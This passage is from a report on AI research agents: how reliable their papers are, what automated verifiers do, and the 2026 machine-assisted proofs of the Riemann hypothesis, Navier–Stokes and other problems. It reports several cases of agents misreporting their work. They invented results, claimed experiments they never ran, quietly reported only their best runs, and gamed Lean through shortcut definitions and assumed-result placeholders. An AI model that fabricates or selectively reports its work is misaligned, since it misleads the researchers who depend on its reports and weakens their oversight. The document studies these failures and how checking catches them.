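Earlier tests found more fabrication. Lee and colleagues note that MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine learning research, found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. The agents used in those tests are now well out of date.

Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues studied two complete research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, which had produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), they describe four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing performance measures, and selecting results after seeing them. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Shah presented the work at a research integrity conference in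 May 2026. According to Shah, the systems made up results when experiments went wrong, and ran an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome.

Shah said finding this took "a lot of sleuthing", so a researcher using such a system could publish invented results without knowing it. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory and later co-led the experiment with 936 agents, said the findings should be taken seriously. He and Jeff Clune, a developer of The AI Scientist, both responded that people should not publish such systems' output unchecked. Someone who checks only the manuscript, though, would miss the faults that Shah's team found in the process behind it.

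*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested six research systems, including these two, on summaries of eight prize-winning machine learning papers. Of 48 attempts, three produced nothing and eight produced papers too short to review. Ten of the remaining 37 papers passed automated review, but 59% of the human reviews of those ten complained of fabricated or unsupported claims.

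The three human reviewers for each paper knew it was machine-written, which may have made them more suspicious, but they may also have missed invented results. One system, CycleResearcher, writes text but runs no experiments, so any new experimental result it reports must be invented. Reviewers flagged its papers in only 33% of reviews, the lowest rate of the four systems with accepted papers. They evidently couldn't tell from the text that it had run no experiments. Most of the systems used GPT-4o or o3-mini, so the study is a weak guide to current agents, but it shows that even a suspicious reader can verify little without the files.

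### Whether agents misreport their work

The studies of newer agents seem to contradict each other. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no sign that the final papers hid or distorted results. In the same year, Lee and colleagues failed 84% of submissions on integrity. Both studies included Claude Opus 4.8. It produced two honest papers for CRUX, but all 15 of its papers for *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check, and the judge found false claims of completed work in nine.

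Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Kirgis and colleagues' CRUX check looked for deception that makes a paper more convincing. Lee and colleagues' judge failed a paper for any important mismatch with the records, such as claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, or ten repetitions when there were nine. An honest but careless agent would therefore pass the CRUX check but fail Lee and colleagues' check. Papers failed the judge's requirements against hard-coded results, which are closer to deception, only about 1% of the time.

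The tasks also allowed different shortcuts. The two CRUX agents could abandon their original aim and report a negative result, and both did. The *Into the Unknown* specifications require long lists of experiments, which give an agent many more opportunities to claim work it hasn't done.

Supervision may also have helped. In the CRUX runs, subagents misreported their results five times, and the main agent caught every case because it was told to check their work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research systems, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although a check confirmed none. The false claims stopped only when the developer built mandatory checks into the system.

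Chance could also explain part of the difference. If 60% of Opus 4.8's papers contained false claims of completed work, as the judge found, two papers would both be free of them 16% of the time.

Selective reporting is harder to classify, because every number in the paper can be real. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise InnovationEval, an October 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents tried to improve machine learning methods. The agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their logs show they were aware of what they were doing. After Epoch AI removed the selection its rules didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

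As with repeated significance tests, picking the best of several runs can make chance look like improvement. If ten identical training runs differ only by chance, the best will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean.

The judge in *Into the Unknown* found selective reporting in only 5% of the checks it made for that problem. Agents may report selectively less often when their task has no single score to maximise, or the judge may have missed some cases. An agent that never invents a number can still mislead readers by reporting selectively, so the person checking its work needs to see every run.

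## Original results where the answer can be checked automatically

The agents in CRUX and *Into the Unknown* fell short on questions where an expert had to judge whether the work was good enough. Agents have done much better where a program can check the answer. In 2026 they produced original results that could be checked this way, including proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

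### How a verifier replaces the published number

An agent replicating a study can compare each attempt with the published number. An original study has no such number, but some problems have a verifier, a procedure that automatically decides whether an output is correct or better than another. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. An agent with a verifier can therefore make many attempts and discard the failures without human help.

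The verifier has to be strict, because most attempts fail. If one idea in 650 is right, a reviewer who accepts it and 5% of the wrong ones will pass about 32 wrong ideas. Ten times as many attempts would produce ten right ideas and more than 320 wrong ones that someone would still have to sort out. A verifier that never accepts a wrong idea would leave only the ten right ones.

Proof checkers come close to this standard. Lean, which checked the proofs described below, is a programming language for writing proofs as code. A small program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

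### Two thirds of the zeros

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as input, and the points where it equals zero describe how prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line, called the critical line. For more than a century nobody could prove this, so mathematicians instead proved that at least some percentage of them do. By 2020 they had raised that percentage to about 42%.

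In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this share to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the full hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Most of Sumner's messages during that time were encouragement, such as "keep going".

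Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), an annotated transcript, follows the subagent that found the central idea. The subagent had a matrix that it could calculate from either the zeros or the prime numbers. Its task was to put an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line by counting the matrix's negative eigenvalues. (Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, and a negative one also reverses direction.) After 50 minutes, the subagent concluded that it would find no negative eigenvalues in any range it could compute. An hour and a half later, it was counting the positive eigenvalues instead.

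A simplified version of the argument is short. Take a range with N zeros, L of them on the line. The others come in mirror-image pairs on either side of it, so there are (N − L)/2 pairs. Each zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each pair. If P is the number of positive eigenvalues, then

P ≤ L + (N − L)/2, which rearranges to L ≥ 2P − N

If P is at least three quarters of N, at least half of the zeros must be on the line. A standard inequality gives a minimum for P:

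P ≥ (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)

The agent could calculate both sums from prime numbers without knowing where any of the zeros were. In its theory, this minimum was 0.750 × N, and test calculations gave 0.766, 0.762 and later 0.757.

The subagent then listed reasons its result might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new", and asked for reviewers who would try to refute it. The main agent also predicted that it would find a mistake. Instead, a second run the next morning raised the share from a half to two thirds.

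Other subagents looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already published it. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof and wrote a shorter version, while Claude and another employee translated it into Lean. Alpöge and Furman state in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) that Claude discovered and wrote the argument, and that they verified it and take responsibility for it.

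The number of attempts doesn't weaken this result, because a proof is just as valid after 650 failures as after none. By contrast, if an analyst ran 650 statistical tests and reported one significant result, readers should distrust it. The number of attempts does matter for estimating how often agents succeed, and one published success on one problem isn't enough to estimate that rate.

Claude combined known methods in a new way, joining recent work on the spacing of zeros to a paper from 2000, and other mathematicians quickly built on the result. By September, *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (Lamzouri, 2026) had given a simpler proof of the same bounds, along with two estimates that Claude's paper lacks. By October, a series of small improvements had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that are both on the line and simple (not repeated) from 67.25% to more than 67.35%,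 the bound in *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026).

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Larger results followed within weeks. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. In September OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean version, that a smooth force acting on a fluid initially at rest can produce a singularity in finite time. At a singularity, some quantity becomes infinite and the equations stop describing the flow. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and that writing and checking the Lean version took another 17. The proof does not cover the case without an outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician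 just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on 20 November.

In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The proof settles half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

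On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. This means that, for large n, the fastest possible method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. The best earlier methods took about n^2.37, and many researchers had expected the minimum to be about n².

The best-known result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which Alpöge released on 20 November. It supersedes the August result about how many zeros lie on the critical line. This was more of a collaboration than the August run because Alpöge had guided Claude towards the right approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

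Understanding AI reports that OpenAI released 706 results at once in October. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that hundreds of long-standing open problems have been solved with AI since September.

### Swarms of off-the-shelf agents

The August zeta result, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the Riemann proof all depended on models that the public couldn't use. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work at Purdue University, tested what agents on ordinary subscriptions could do in theoretical research. Most of their runs used GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. The procedure had three parts:

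1. They described a topic or a whole field, without suggesting any scientific ideas.
2. They gave the agents papers and software, with permission to get more.
3. They told the agents to make substantial, original and correct progress and not to stop. A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and the agents were to use a formal proof or an independent calculation wherever the subject allowed one.

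The subscriptions cost $800 a month, though the same usage at pay-per-use prices would have cost more than $15,000 in the first four weeks. In that time the agents produced material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts. Almost half of the 45 concern optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The rest cover quantum algorithms for optimisation, thermodynamics, transport and how particles clump together. The agents also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments in a sixth area, catalysis, but nobody has carried them out.

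Gusev and Bernal Neira describe most of the output as the small steps of ordinary research. One draft, for example, is about how large a heat bath must be for a system of size N that is changing phase. Earlier work had shown that a bath of order N² is enough, and the agents claim that the exact scale is N^1.5. For a system of 10,000 particles, the bath would be about a hundred times smaller. A few drafts contain larger claims, including the disproof of a published conjecture, with the main result proved in Lean.

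#### A faulty checker

The agents sometimes had to build their own verifier, and one of these had a serious fault. It certified lower bounds, which are guarantees that no solution to an optimisation problem can be better than a certain value. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later audited the verifier and found that it accepted steps it should have rejected. After the agents repaired it, only 188 of the bounds passed, and a new round of work brought the total to 203.

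The audit showed that the justifications for the rejected bounds were invalid, but it didn't show that any of the bounds was false. Until the audit, the agents had relied on a verifier that accepted invalid arguments. Lean is safer because many people have tested it and the agent being checked didn't write it.

#### Review as the bottleneck

Gusev and Bernal Neira have read only part of the output. They found no major scientific error in that part, but have not yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts. Reviewing all 45 papers and eight programmes at three working days each would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. They conclude that the bottleneck in research has moved from producing results to reviewing them.

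The three days are an assumption, and the size of a backlog doesn't indicate its quality. In a screening of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which they also describe, agents flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that graders examined, 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful, and most of those 13 were rediscoveries. If the 45 potential papers fared similarly, about three would be meaningful. They may do much better, since newer models wrote them and fresh agents had already reviewed them, but experts would have to read them to find out.

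The claim about the bottleneck has better support than any estimate of the papers' quality. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists, and 46% of those who save time with AI said they spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A Lean proof reduces this work because nobody has to check its steps by hand. Someone still has to read the statement, search for earlier versions and decide whether the result matters.

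### Research scored by a number

Outside mathematics, the verifier is usually a score, such as a model's accuracy on data it hasn't seen. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat expert humans at raising such a score. In one, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher (Wen and colleagues, 2026), agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The trained model's performance showed whether a method worked, and the agents did better than the human researchers in a limited comparison. People had already chosen the problem and the measure, so the agents only had to search for methods.

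NatureBench covers more fields, with tasks from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The best agent beat the published result on 17.8% of the tasks, mostly by turning them into standard prediction problems. These results are original in that nobody had reached those scores before. But a paper in *Nature* usually also explains something about the world, and a more accurate prediction may not improve that explanation. The agents tested were older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so 17.8% is probably too low for current models.

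Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a third example, Google's ScientistTwo. It worked on 107 problems from conference papers, each with a dataset and a program to score results, and reportedly improved on the published method in 86. The average cost was about $3,800 per problem in a sample of 33. Nine human reviewers judged 33 of its papers to be as good as accepted papers written by people.

For coding and experiments, ScientistTwo used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that wrote the two papers rejected in CRUX. Having a score to aim for may explain much of the difference, because with one, the CRUX agents would have seen early that their approach was failing. But the two studies also differ in their tasks and scaffolds, and most of the evidence for ScientistTwo comes from its developers.

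A score is also less reliable than a proof checker, because an agent that makes many attempts can get a high score partly by luck, as in Shin's forecasting experiment and Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Scoring the final method once on fresh data guards against this, but the agent can't use those data to guide its search.

#### The pace on well-specified tasks

Agents are improving quickly at tasks with clear goals. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

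Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also doesn't cover tasks without a clear specification, so progress on open-ended questions like those in CRUX could be slower.

### When the agent can't see the test

Agents can do poorly on scientific tasks even when their answers can be checked automatically. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, has 70 tasks that scientists contributed from their own work, such as classifying how lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drain or locating a crack from measurements of a structure. A program grades every task. When the benchmark came out in August 2026, Terminal-Bench reported that the best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 30.0% of the tasks.

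That result is weaker evidence against the importance of verifiers than it seems, because the tests here measure the finished work without helping the agent search for it. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, explains on its *Terminal-Bench-Science* page that each run keeps the agent's working environment separate from the one used for grading. The agent can write its own checks, but it can't submit an attempt, see the score and try again. In the zeta run, by contrast, the subagents could compare each idea with known zeros as they worked.

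The low score was also partly by design. Scientists proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers turned away those that current models could already solve easily. They calibrated the final set against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither could be expected to do well. Newer models have done much better on the same 70 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's later leaderboard:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Tasks solved |
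|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 10.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 63.3% |

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite different figures from the models' developers, 53% for Fable 5.1 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra. By either set of figures, the best score more than doubled between models released six weeks apart. The tests didn't change, so the gain came from the models and their scaffolds. A verifier lets an agent search for an answer, but the agent must also be capable enough to find a right one within a limited number of attempts.

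GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80% of its attempts in mathematics, 59% in the physical sciences and 60% in the life sciences. This fits the idea that agents do better when they can check their own work, though each field has fewer than 20 tasks. But it also scored 79% in the Earth sciences, where checking is not obviously easier than in physics.

### What a proof checker can't settle

#### The right statement

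A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is what the author says it is. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. An author can also redefine basic ideas, such as what a whole number is, so that a famous theorem becomes easy to prove.

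Models do take such shortcuts. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a case in which Lean accepted a group of agents' work on 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs for using a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Lean can list everything a proof assumes, which exposes the placeholder. The list doesn't expose a bad definition, because the proof is valid and only the meaning of the statement has changed. People can also write a bad definition by accident. In one physics formalisation, a theorem was supposed to apply to a whole class of functions, but the class as written contained only the function that is zero everywhere.

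The Riemann hypothesis was well suited to automatic checking because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an accurate statement of it. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 parts of the proof compiled without errors and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

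New theorems rarely have a statement that experts have already checked. For the results from Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents, someone who knows the field has to compare each Lean statement with the claim in the draft. This is much less work than checking a proof, since a statement is usually far shorter.

#### Importance

A correct theorem may be trivial or useless, and proof checkers can't detect this. The Riemann hypothesis was clearly important long before Claude worked on it. Many other theorems assume it is true, so its proof makes them all unconditional, even if nobody understands the proof.

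Mathematicians also hoped that a proof would bring new ideas, and it is too early to say whether this one does. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that no conventional explanation of the argument exists yet. Alpöge wrote that the Lean code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and suggested that much of it may be unnecessary. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, said he was excited by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

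In the Riemann and Navier–Stokes work, people supplied a question already known to be important. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents chose their own problems within a field. Lean can check their proofs, but specialists will have to decide whether the problems were worth solving.

#### Credit

The Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute over credit, which a proof checker cannot resolve. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to produce singularities using an irregular force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year extending it to smooth forces with help from Claude and Codex, and they posted proofs for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by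 credit controversy* (2026) describes the underlying worry about whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished work.

Credit was also a problem with the Yang–Mills proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the experts who accepted the proof, said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it builds on. An agent can combine many published ideas in a few days, and a Lean file does not have to cite their sources.

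The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium Prize problem, has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute wrote the rules "in a pre-AI era".
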